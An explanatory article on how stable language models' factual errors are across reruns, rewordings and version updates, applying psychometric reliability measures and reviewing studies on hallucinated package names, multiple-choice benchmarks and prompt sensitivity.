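# Are a language model's factual errors stable across reruns and version updates?

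## What does it mean for a model's error to be stable?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a model presents a false statement as fact, the statement is called a hallucination. A rerun means asking the same question again in a new conversation with the same settings, and it may produce the same false statement, a different one or the right answer. A version update means the developer replaces the model with a later release, which may or may not make the same mistake.

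Psychologists have long faced the same problem. A pupil who fails a test may lack the knowledge or may have had a bad morning, and a single test can't show which. Reliability theory, a branch of psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement), separates lasting differences from measurement noise. It helps to work out how much of a language model's failure is due to the model and how much to the particular run.

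### Why the same question can get different answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, a token comes to roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this as a function, which in words is

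P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 30% (the figures are invented). If the next token is drawn at random from these probabilities, about three reruns in ten will end in a false statement. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which gives about 84% and 16%. At a temperature of 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most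 probable token, so the answer is "Canberra" every time.

Greedy decoding avoids the error here only because the right answer was more probable. If "Sydney" had a 60% probability, sampling would produce it in about six of ten reruns, but greedy decoding would produce it in all of them. Getting the same answer every time at temperature 0 therefore doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Most real answers also run to many tokens, often after a long stretch of reasoning, and two reruns can diverge at any token.

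Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, although greedy decoding is deterministic in theory and Ye and colleagues describe it that way. Many current models no longer accept a temperature of 0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page on a model from June 2026, gives 1.0 as the only permitted value. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers quote a similar error message from GPT-5 models. This restriction matters when reading older studies, because many of them used greedy decoding. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review written for psychologists, points out that the most repeatable setting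 may also be the least like ordinary use.

### What has to stay the same

Researchers count a model's errors using benchmark questions, which are fixed questions with reference answers. A person, or a second language model acting as judge, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The share of replies marked wrong over many reruns estimates the per-question error rate, which is the probability that the model answers that question wrongly. An error is stable if the model gets the question wrong on all or nearly all reruns, and varying if it gets the question wrong on some reruns and right on others.

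All this assumes that the same model answers each time, but using the same model name doesn't always guarantee that. A snapshot is a supposedly fixed model, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page of a recent model, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that the provider can reassign to a new model. For example, `chat-latest` leads to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases or updates of it on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6. A researcher who put a question to `chat-latest` in mid-May and again in July was probably not asking the same model.

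The format of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether the name refers to a fixed version. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says this is a common confusion. Starting with the 4.6 generation, the company keeps the weights and configuration behind each name fixed and releases any update under a new name. Anthropic says that changes to the surrounding machinery, such as safety classifiers or the sampling logic, still occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

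### Four levels at which an error can recur

When people report that an error "came back", they may mean any of four things, depending on what changed between the times they asked the question.

- On a rerun, nothing changes except the random draws.
- On a rewording, the question keeps its meaning and loses its exact form.
- At a later date under the same name, the wording is identical, but the provider may have moved an alias or altered the machinery around a snapshot. A change in behaviour over time behind an unchanged name is drift.
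- In the next version, the model itself is different, and openly so.

An error that is stable at one level may not be stable at another. A model could give the wrong year for a treaty in all fifty reruns of a question, then give the right year when the question names the signatories in a different order. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) therefore uses multiple-choice questions to separate "prompt-agnostic errors", which persist when the prompt changes, from "randomness". It does this question by question because two prompts can yield nearly the same average accuracy while different questions fail under each. Lin cites a 2025 experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. The experiment does not measure factual errors, since moral dilemmas have no reference answer, but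 it illustrates a weakness of plain reruns, which could not have revealed the effect of the labels because they keep the labels fixed.

Researchers need good records to tell afterwards whether a changed answer came from a random draw or from a different model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks them to record the provider, model version, query date and sampling settings, and lists unannounced provider updates among the common reasons why a study cannot be repeated.

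Stable errors can also differ in whether the wrong answer stays the same. A model asked ten times who wrote an obscure novel might name ten different wrong authors, or the same wrong author every time. The error is stable in both cases, but an attentive user would be suspicious of ten different names and could mistake one repeated name for knowledge.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer and, where it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. An automatic test then checked whether the answers entailed one another. If all 16 meant the same thing, the error counted as "self-consistent", and otherwise as "inconsistent". Because one deviating answer makes an error "inconsistent", that group includes both questions the model often gets right and questions it always gets wrong but in various ways. This split is therefore not quite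 the same as the one between stable and varying errors, and percentages from one do not translate directly into the other.

### Two models with the same score

Two imaginary models repeatedly take the same 100-question benchmark. Model A fails the same 30 questions every time and gets the other 70 right. Model B has an independent 30% chance of failing each question on each run. Both get 30 wrong on average.

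A single run is not enough to tell A and B apart. B's failure count varies, mostly between 21 and 39, but any list of failures it produces could also come from a model that, like A, fails the same questions every time. On a second run, A fails the same 30 questions. B also fails about 30, but only about nine of them are questions it failed before (30% of 30). About 21 errors seem to have disappeared and another 21 to have appeared, although the model has not changed. If a version update had fallen between the two runs, both changes would have been attributed to it. After ten runs, A has still failed only its original 30 questions, while B has failed about 97 of the 100 at least once.

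This difference matters in practice. If a thousand people each ask all 100 questions once, either model gives about 30,000 wrong answers. A's all fall on the same 30 questions, and everyone who asks them gets a wrong answer. If the false answer is also the same each time, people who compare answers will only confirm each other's mistake. But because there are only 30 errors, whoever runs the system can list them and correct each one, for instance by supplying the right facts along with the question.

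A list of B's errors would be useless because nearly every question would end up on it, but asking each question several times and taking the majority answer helps. The chance of a wrong result falls from 30% to about 22% with three tries, 16% with five, 8% with eleven and under 3% with 21. If B's wrong answers differ from one another, voting works even better, because the right answer only needs to be the most common. Voting doesn't help with A, which gets the same 30 questions wrong however often the user asks. Voting makes results worse on any question with an error rate above one half if the wrong answers agree, for the same reason that greedy decoding does.

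Real models are messier than either of these. They will have an error rate of 0 on some questions, 1 on others and somewhere in between on the rest, and the proportions have to be measured.

### True scores and noise

Classical test theory, which the psychometrician Melvin Novick codified in 1966, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error.

"Error" in this equation means measurement error, the chance variation in a score from one sitting to another, not factual mistakes. "Noise" is the safer word when discussing both. The true score is the average a test-taker would reach over endless repetitions of the same test. We can't measure that average for people, because they remember the questions and get tired. A model with no memory feature on carries nothing over from one fresh conversation to the next, so an evaluator can get close to its true score by rerunning the test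 more times.

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Model B's true score is 0.7 on every question, but each run gives a 1 or a 0. The difference between that score and 0.7 is noise, and so are all the differences between questions in B's results. Model A's true score is 1 on 70 questions and 0 on the other 30, and its results have no noise. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from lasting differences between questions, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B.

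A model can be perfectly reliable in this sense and still be wrong, as A is about 30 things. Lin notes that agreement between repeated tests shows only that random error is absent, so scores can be reproducible and still invalid. A clinical thermometer in boiling water, for example, returns the same maximum reading every time. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined 440 pairings of a model with a concept and found that, at the same level of benchmark knowledge, models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. The link holds only between models, since a given model's consistency on a concept did not predict where its mistakes would fall. The evidence for the link also weakens (to p = 0.036) once the analysis accounts for results from the same model being related, so it is a reason for caution but does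 not establish a general rule.

Two of the ways psychometricians estimate reliability fit the levels of recurrence well. Test-retest reliability is how well results agree between runs of the same test, which covers reruns and, if the model and settings are unchanged, runs on later dates. Parallel-forms reliability is how well results agree between differently worded forms of the same question. Lin gives coefficients of 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for established tests of people. Neither method fits a version update, because the new version is in effect a new test-taker, and in Lin's view earlier reliability evidence no longer applies after an update.

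### What "trait" can mean for a model

In psychology, a trait is an enduring tendency, such as shyness, while a state is temporary. The word "trait" fits software awkwardly, so Ye and colleagues define their constructs as systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. A trait in this limited sense is more like the brittleness of glass than a person's character, because it summarises what happens under stated conditions.

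A claim that an error is stable needs to state the conditions under which it holds. In a 2024 study covered in Lin's review, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire held steady for about four months and across two versions of the model, but they shifted when a prompt assigned it a different character. Lin calls the stability of such "traits" ambiguous. It is also doubtful whether a model's anxiety score refers to anything in the model. Factual errors are easier to deal with in this respect, because a wrong capital city is wrong by an outside standard, and it only remains to find out how regularly the model gives it.

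Model B's overall error rate is a kind of trait, since it stays within a few questions of 30% from run to run. But the model has no lasting error profile, because the set of questions it fails changes.

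## How is the stability of errors measured?

Let pᵢ be a model's error rate on question i. For model A, pᵢ is 1 on 30 questions and 0 on the other 70, while for model B it is 0.3 on all 100.

### Variance between and within questions

Since the subject is errors, it is convenient to score a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. (The variances come out the same either way.) Over many runs these scores vary for two reasons. Some questions have higher error rates than others, and a question whose error rate lies between 0 and 1 gives different results on different runs. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

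total variance = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Var(pᵢ) is the variance between questions, the average squared distance of the error rates pᵢ from their mean. The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance within a question. It is 0 if the model always or never gets the question wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model gets it wrong half the time.

A's mean error rate is 0.3. Thirty of its questions lie 0.7 above that mean and seventy lie 0.3 below it, so the variance between questions is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and the variance within questions is 0. B has no variance between questions and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within them. The totals match because, for right-or-wrong results, the total variance equals m(1 − m), where m is the mean error rate. The mean error rate therefore determines the total variance, but not how much of it is between questions rather than within them.

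A third imaginary model, C, is closer to real ones. It always gets 60 questions right, always gets 20 wrong and has a 50% chance of getting each of the last 20 right, so its average error rate is again 30%. Its variance within questions is 20% of 0.25, or 0.05, which leaves 0.16 between questions.

The variance within questions also determines how often two runs agree. Both runs are wrong with probability pᵢ² and both are right with probability (1 − pᵢ)², so they agree with probability 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Two runs of A therefore agree on 100% of questions, two runs of B on 58% and two runs of C on 90%.

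In practice the true error rates are unknown, and estimates based on a few runs are biased. If a model gets a question wrong half the time, two runs will agree half the time and then appear to show no variation. Averaged over many such questions, the simple estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) from two runs is 0.125, half the true value. Chance also makes questions look more different than they are. After two runs, B's observed error rates would be a mixture of 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the true rate is 0.3 on every question.

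Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use standard corrections for both distortions. With R runs, they multiply the estimate of the variance within questions by R/(R − 1), then divide the result by R and subtract that from the observed variance between questions. With a single run, the first step would divide by zero, so one run can't show how stable a model's errors are. In their data, two or three runs were enough to estimate the share of variance that lies between questions to within about 0.1 on average.

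### The reliability coefficient

That share is the reliability coefficient of a single run, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The coefficient equals 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.16/0.21 = 0.76 for C. It is also the expected correlation between the results of two runs across all the questions. According to the Wiley Encyclopedia of Clinical Trials (2008), the coefficient reaches 1 when there is no variation within the things measured. The exception is a model that gets every question right on every run. It is perfectly stable, but its results don't vary within or between questions, so the formula gives 0/0.

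Zhou and colleagues measured coefficients from 0.59 to 0.95 for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. The study measured whether programs passed their tests rather than whether factual answers were correct, but the pattern resembles model C. The FRAMES benchmark is closer to the subject because its questions require facts from several documents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran 50 of its questions up to 64 times each and found coefficients between about 0.50 and 0.71. Some of their systems could search the web, which adds a source of variation that a model answering from memory doesn't have.

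Two published intraclass correlation coefficients may not measure the same thing. Shrout and Fleiss, in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), distinguish six forms, and the right one depends on the statistical model and on how the results will be used. The forms differ partly in whether they describe the reliability of a single run or of the average of several.

### Averaging over several runs

If an evaluator averages K independent runs of each question, the variance between questions stays as it was and the variance within questions shrinks to one K-th. Putting this into the formula for ρ gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

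reliability of the mean of K runs = Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.78 for one run of Llama 3, a 2024 model. For the mean of ten runs, the formula raises this to 7.8/8.02 = 0.97, and three runs are enough to pass 0.90. For model B, the formula gives 0 for any K, because there are no lasting differences between B's questions for averaging to reveal.

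The 0.97 applies to the evaluator's table of error rates, which would look much the same if someone repeated all ten runs. A user who asks once gets a single run, so the relevant figure for them is still 0.78. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of models that classify users' states, therefore recommends interpreting the two figures separately. For one group of its measures, single-run reliability fell substantially between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the reliability of a four-run average stayed comparable, so the averages alone would not have shown the drop.

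### Measures of agreement

Many studies count how often answers agree instead of calculating variances. The table compares several such counts with the reliability coefficient for the three imaginary models, scoring each answer only as right or wrong.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Reliability of one run | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Reliability of the mean of ten runs | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
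| Questions on which two runs agree | 100% | 58% | 90% |
| Questions on which all ten runs agree | 100% | 3% | 80% |
| Questions right on all three of three runs | 70% | 34% | 62.5% |

*Total agreement* is the share of questions on which all N runs agree. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, compute it for both the full text of the replies and the answers extracted from them. Text agreement can be zero even when the answers match perfectly, because any change of phrasing counts as disagreement. Total agreement also falls as N grows (58% for B after two runs, 3% after ten), so a figure is hard to interpret without its N. A question with one stray answer in ten counts the same as one where the answers split evenly.

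*Rethinking Hallucinations* defines *self-consistency* for a single question as the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of its prompt produce the same answer. This measure reflects how unevenly the answers are split. The paper counts a question as consistent if it scores at least 0.8, which, when only two answers occur, means the more common one must appear about 89% of the time. Tan and colleagues used "self-consistent" for a stricter condition, that all 16 of a model's answers mean the same thing. Neither definition depends on whether the answer is true.

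*Ambiguity* is the share of a benchmark's questions on which at least two wordings lead to different answers. It equals 100% minus total agreement, measured across wordings instead of reruns, and has the same weaknesses. Adding wordings can raise it but not lower it.

The share of questions a model gets right on all k runs, often written pass^k, measures correctness as well as consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) plots this share for three runs alongside the individual runs. The measure suits someone who needs an answer to be right every time, but it counts a question the model never gets right the same as one it missed once.

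Combining these counts can show more than any one of them alone. In 2024, Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 multiple-choice college mathematics questions ten times at temperature 0. The model was right on all ten runs for 44 questions and right at least once for 88, which leaves 44 varying errors and 12 questions it never got right. The extracted answer was identical on all ten runs for 50 questions. These include the 44 it always got right, so it must have chosen the same wrong option every time on the other six. On the remaining six of the 12 it never got right, it switched between wrong options. The variance equation can't distinguish these two groups of six because it only includes whether each answer is right or wrong.

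### Wordings and judges

Rerunning a benchmark with the same wording cannot separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of the question itself. For example, a hypothetical model D fails the same 30 of 100 questions on every run. After an evaluator rewords the whole benchmark, D again fails 30 questions on every run, but only 20 of them are the same as before. Its rerun reliability is 1 under either wording, but its reliability between the two wordings is much lower. Both versions fail for 20% of the questions, whereas unrelated failures would produce 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Dividing the excess of 0.11 by the total variance of 0.21 gives a coefficient of 0.52.

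Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, deals with several such sources of noise at once. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, meaning the things the scores should tell apart, which here are the questions. The conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the wording, the run and the judge, are the facets. An experiment that combines them systematically yields a separate variance for each facet and for its interaction with the questions. With wordings and runs as the only facets, the coefficient is

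Q / [Q + QW/n_w + E/(n_w × n_r)],

where Q is the variance between questions that persists across wordings, QW is the variance that arises because a new wording makes different questions fail, and E is the variation between runs. The evaluator averages over n_w wordings with n_r runs of each. For model D, Q is 0.11, QW is 0.10 and E is 0. Ten reruns of one wording leave the coefficient at 0.52, while one run of each of two wordings raises it to 0.11/0.16 = 0.69.

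Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a larger example with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination of model and wording. Median agreement between runs of the same combination is 0.93. When differences between wordings and between models also count as noise, the coefficient for one grade is 0.74. Five runs of the same combination raise it only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. The sizes of these effects depend on the simulation's settings and don't show how real models behave, but the same calculations can be applied to real data.

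These coefficients concern how questions or texts compare with one another. If a wording raised every question's error rate by the same amount, the overall score would change but the coefficients would not fall. Kishore gives a second coefficient for cases where the absolute level matters, which is lower, at 0.67 for a single grade.

Measurements confirm that reruns and rewordings need separate figures. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure payment, and measured the payment at which each model was indifferent between the two. For Claude Opus 5, this point varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens (the game's currency). It shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model was given all the possible payments together or one at a time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it barely changed in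 either test. The study measured preferences, which have no right answer, but the same design would work for factual questions.

Judges also add noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models repeatedly scored the quality of answers to 29 questions, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores came from differences between repeated gradings. Checking a short factual answer against a reference should be easier than rating quality, so this figure probably overstates the noise in factual grading. If a judge grades each rerun only once, its inconsistency adds to the variance within questions and makes the tested model look less stable than it is. Having the judge grade the same stored answer several times separates the judge's inconsistency from the model's, but it doesn't catch mistakes the judge makes consistently. For example, a judge that always rejects a correct answer because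 of an unusual spelling makes the tested model appear to have a perfectly stable error.

### Measuring questions or measuring models

So far the coefficient has measured how well a run distinguishes questions from one another. Most benchmarks are meant to distinguish models, so the numerator has to be the variance between models. A, B and C all have an average error rate of 30%, so that variance is zero, and the reliability coefficient with models as the objects is also zero. The same is true of several copies of A, even though A's coefficient with questions as the objects is 1, so a report of "high reliability" is incomplete unless it names the objects.

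*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 gradings, treating the tested systems as the objects of measurement. In this setting, judges' disagreement over which systems are better is also a source of noise. With a single judge, adding questions doesn't remove that disagreement, because the same judge grades every answer. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, one judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could reach a coefficient of at most 0.60 with judges drawn from a panel of nine, or about 0.80 with only the six current ones. When judges compared two answers directly, the limit rose to 0.99. Someone studying one model's errors with one judge would not see this disagreement, which appears only when several judges grade several systems.

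### How the coefficient can mislead

Because lasting differences are in the numerator, including questions of very unequal difficulty in a benchmark can be enough to raise the coefficient. If an evaluator adds 100 questions that model B always gets right and 100 that it always gets wrong, the coefficient for the combined test rises from 0 to 0.71, although B's answers to the original 100 are as erratic as before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in their programming results was low partly because most of the problems were very easy or very hard for the models.

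The coefficient can also be low when runs agree closely. A model with a 1% error rate on every question has a coefficient of 0, yet two of its runs agree on 98% of questions. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox, after Hedge, Powell and Sumner's *The reliability paradox* (2017). For example, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, and one large project reproduced this effect in every attempt. But the size of the effect differs little from person to person, so its test-retest reliability is often low, as *Reliability and statistical power* notes. Experimenters call such an effect reliable because everyone shows it, but that uniformity makes it unreliable for ranking people.

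The paradox affects published results for language models. Mustahsan and colleagues report that GPT-4o with web search solved 6.6% of the hardest tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with a coefficient of 0.30, and they call single-run results there essentially unreliable. GPT-5 solved 44.2%, with a coefficient of 0.63. But by the formula for agreement between two runs, two runs of GPT-4o would have given the same result on about 91% of tasks, nearly always failure, compared with just over 80% for GPT-5. GPT-5's coefficient was higher because its results differed more between tasks, even though its individual results were less repeatable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares different set-ups of AI agents. On one task, the coefficient fell to 0.07 among serious attempts because nearly all the set-ups relied on the same specialist model and scored about the same.

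The coefficient is safer to compare between models with equal average scores on the same questions, because their total variance is then the same and a lower coefficient must mean more variance within questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that are both 73% accurate, with coefficients of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the first would agree on about 87% of tasks, and two runs of the second on about 72%. If the averages differ, the variance within questions is a better guide to repeatability than the coefficient. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses a measure of this kind, the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² over all questions. Each question's value is 1 if the result never changes and 0 if it is equally likely to be right or wrong, regardless of the results on other questions.

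None of these variances depends on which answers are correct. If all right and wrong answers were swapped, pᵢ would become 1 − pᵢ and the coefficient would stay the same. Kishore built a bias towards longer texts into the simulated graders, and it increased the apparent signal. The reliability analysis and the usual checks of agreement with human graders did not detect the bias, and only a separate test for an effect of length revealed it.

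A model's average accuracy can stay steady even when many of its individual answers change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* reports that several older open models gave different answers to more than half the questions in the medical benchmark Med-HALT when the wording changed, with almost no effect on their accuracy.

All the formulas also assume the runs are independent. Memory features break this assumption, which is one reason Lin recommends testing through a developer interface instead of a chat website. Caching, where a server stores a reply and returns it when the same request comes in again, is harder to notice. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings in Anand's experiment were exact copies from a cache, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem because the responses carried identification numbers.

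## Does a model repeat the same false answer when asked again?

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from a public repository. A model writing a program sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. These hallucinations are easy to study because anyone can check a name against the repository's list and see whether two invented names are the same.

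*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models from 2023 and early 2024. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rerun test covered only Python and four of the models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). The researchers drew 500 prompts at random from those that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The original invented name came back more than once in 58% of cases, and all ten times in 43%. It never came back in 39%.

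Some invented names are more likely than others to return on a rerun. In all four models, the number of times a name returned peaked at zero and at ten, with only 18% of names in between. This pattern would be almost impossible if every name had the same chance of returning. The names returned in roughly half of all reruns, so that shared chance would have to be about one half. Most names would then return four, five or six times, while only about one in a thousand would return all ten times, and equally few would never return. Ten reruns are still too few to measure a name's chance of returning exactly. A name with a 25% chance on each rerun has about a 6% chance of never returning in ten, so some of the names that never returned might do so occasionally if there were more reruns.

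The 43% is a share of the invented names that users encounter, so it probably overstates the share of prompts with a stable error. Suppose 100 prompts each produce an invented name in 10% of runs, and another ten prompts do so in every run. A single run of all 110 yields about ten invented names from each group. About half of a sample drawn from these failures would then recur in every run, although only one prompt in eleven has a stable error. The 39% could include prompts that the model gets wrong every time. The count covers only the original name, so a model that invented a new package on every run would fall in this group.

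The sampling settings may also have contributed to the repetition. The paper doesn't give the temperature for the rerun test, but in the main tests the models wrote code at 0.7 and listed the required packages at 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding and makes repeated answers more likely. However, another experiment suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues restricted sampling to the more probable tokens, which should remove names that arise from improbable ones, but the rate of invented names rose by 1.16% on average.

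Invented package names are dangerous when a model repeats them, because an attacker can find a repeated name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the model to recommend it to other people. A name that appears only once is of little use to an attacker, and even a repeated one usually comes from only one model.

### Repeated exam questions

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) tested open models ten times on every question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives their results for three models from 2023 and 2024, as percentages of all questions. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

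| Model | Temperature | Same right answer | No consistent answer | Same wrong answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 43 | 47 | 10 | 59.0 |
| | 0.7 | 24 | 75 | 2 | 52.0 |
| | 1.0 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 42.8 |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 0.3 | 41 | 26 | 33 | 48.5 |
| | 0.7 | 32 | 51 | 17 | 47.8 |
| | 1.0 | 24 | 67 | 10 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 80.5 |
| | 0.7 | 79 | 4 | 17 | 80.5 |
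| | 1.0 | 78 | 6 | 16 | 80.5 |

The largest of the three models makes the fewest errors, but nearly all of its errors are stable. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.3-70B is wrong about 19.5% of the time, and it repeatedly chooses the same wrong option on 17% of the questions. The much smaller Llama-3-8B does this on only 2%, because it seldom gives any answer consistently. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on free-form science questions. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

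How often a model repeats a false answer also depends on the sampling temperature. When the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.0, deepseek-llm-7b loses only two points of accuracy, but its consistent wrong answers fall from 33% of questions to 10%. A percentage of stable errors is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature used.

A model's consistent answers can also be mostly wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues tested BioMistral-7B, a model with extra medical training, on MedQA, a set of questions from the United States medical licensing exam. At a temperature of 0.3, it answered 75% of the questions consistently, and about two thirds of those answers were wrong.

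More capable models show the same tendency on the LSAT, the American admission test for law schools. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares five answers per question from several 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a set of 1,037 questions, a frontier model's five answers agreed 89% to 95% of the time. When such a model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Majority voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and replaced no correct answers with wrong ones. For a small model with seven billion parameters, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 correct ones wrong. The LSAT tests reasoning, though, so these results are only indirect evidence about factual errors.

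### Free-form questions and current models

A four-option multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, so a model is more likely to repeat the same one than on an open question. There is little direct evidence on how often the latest models repeat a false answer to an open factual question. Several studies from 2026 are closely related, but they measure other things.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected data that could show whether models repeat the same false answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each question eight times at a temperature of 1. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. To count as knowing a fact, the model must pass four open questions about it: two wordings in each direction, such as asking which band first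 played at a certain club and where that band first played. By this standard, frontier models that answered without reasoning first could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts. But the scoring treats a question that a model got wrong four times out of eight the same as one it got wrong all eight times, and it ignores whether the false answers agree with one another.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports 30 reruns of each of 15 open questions about H5N1 bird flu. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between replies was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. The study measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so two replies that differ only in a death toll can score as nearly identical. The score also doesn't show whether the repeated answers were true.

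In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) ran 993 questions about Scrum, a method for organising software teams, five times each on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2. Total accuracy varied little between runs, but as with model B, each model could still have missed different questions each time. The researchers also read selected wrong answers and judged the errors to be systematic, for example because a model followed common workplace usage instead of the official rules. Reading selected answers can suggest why a model would repeat an error, but it can't show how often the model did.

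### Errors that survive reruns but not rewording

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On 28% of the questions, everyone who ran the model got repeated answers that agreed with one another and were false. On 50%, at least one person did. The researchers then asked the model 48 questions, each 50 times with the options in the original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. The sample is small and includes right answers as well as wrong ones, but it shows that part of the agreement between reruns came from the position of an option.

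*Rethinking Hallucinations* studies this kind of instability on a larger scale, using 16 open models released between 2021 and 2024 and eight benchmarks, and focuses mainly on three of the benchmarks. For each question, the researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability rather than drawing an answer at random, so any change of answer had to come from the prompt.

| Benchmark | What changed | Versions of each prompt | Accuracy of the 16 models | Questions whose answer changed at least once |
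|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | order of six worked examples before the question | 50 | 20–39% | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (statements from Wikipedia) | automatic paraphrase | 10 | 30–53% | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT (medical exam questions) | order of the options | 20 | 28–40% | 31–70% |

On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across the 20 orders. Its answer still changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its answer on 31%.

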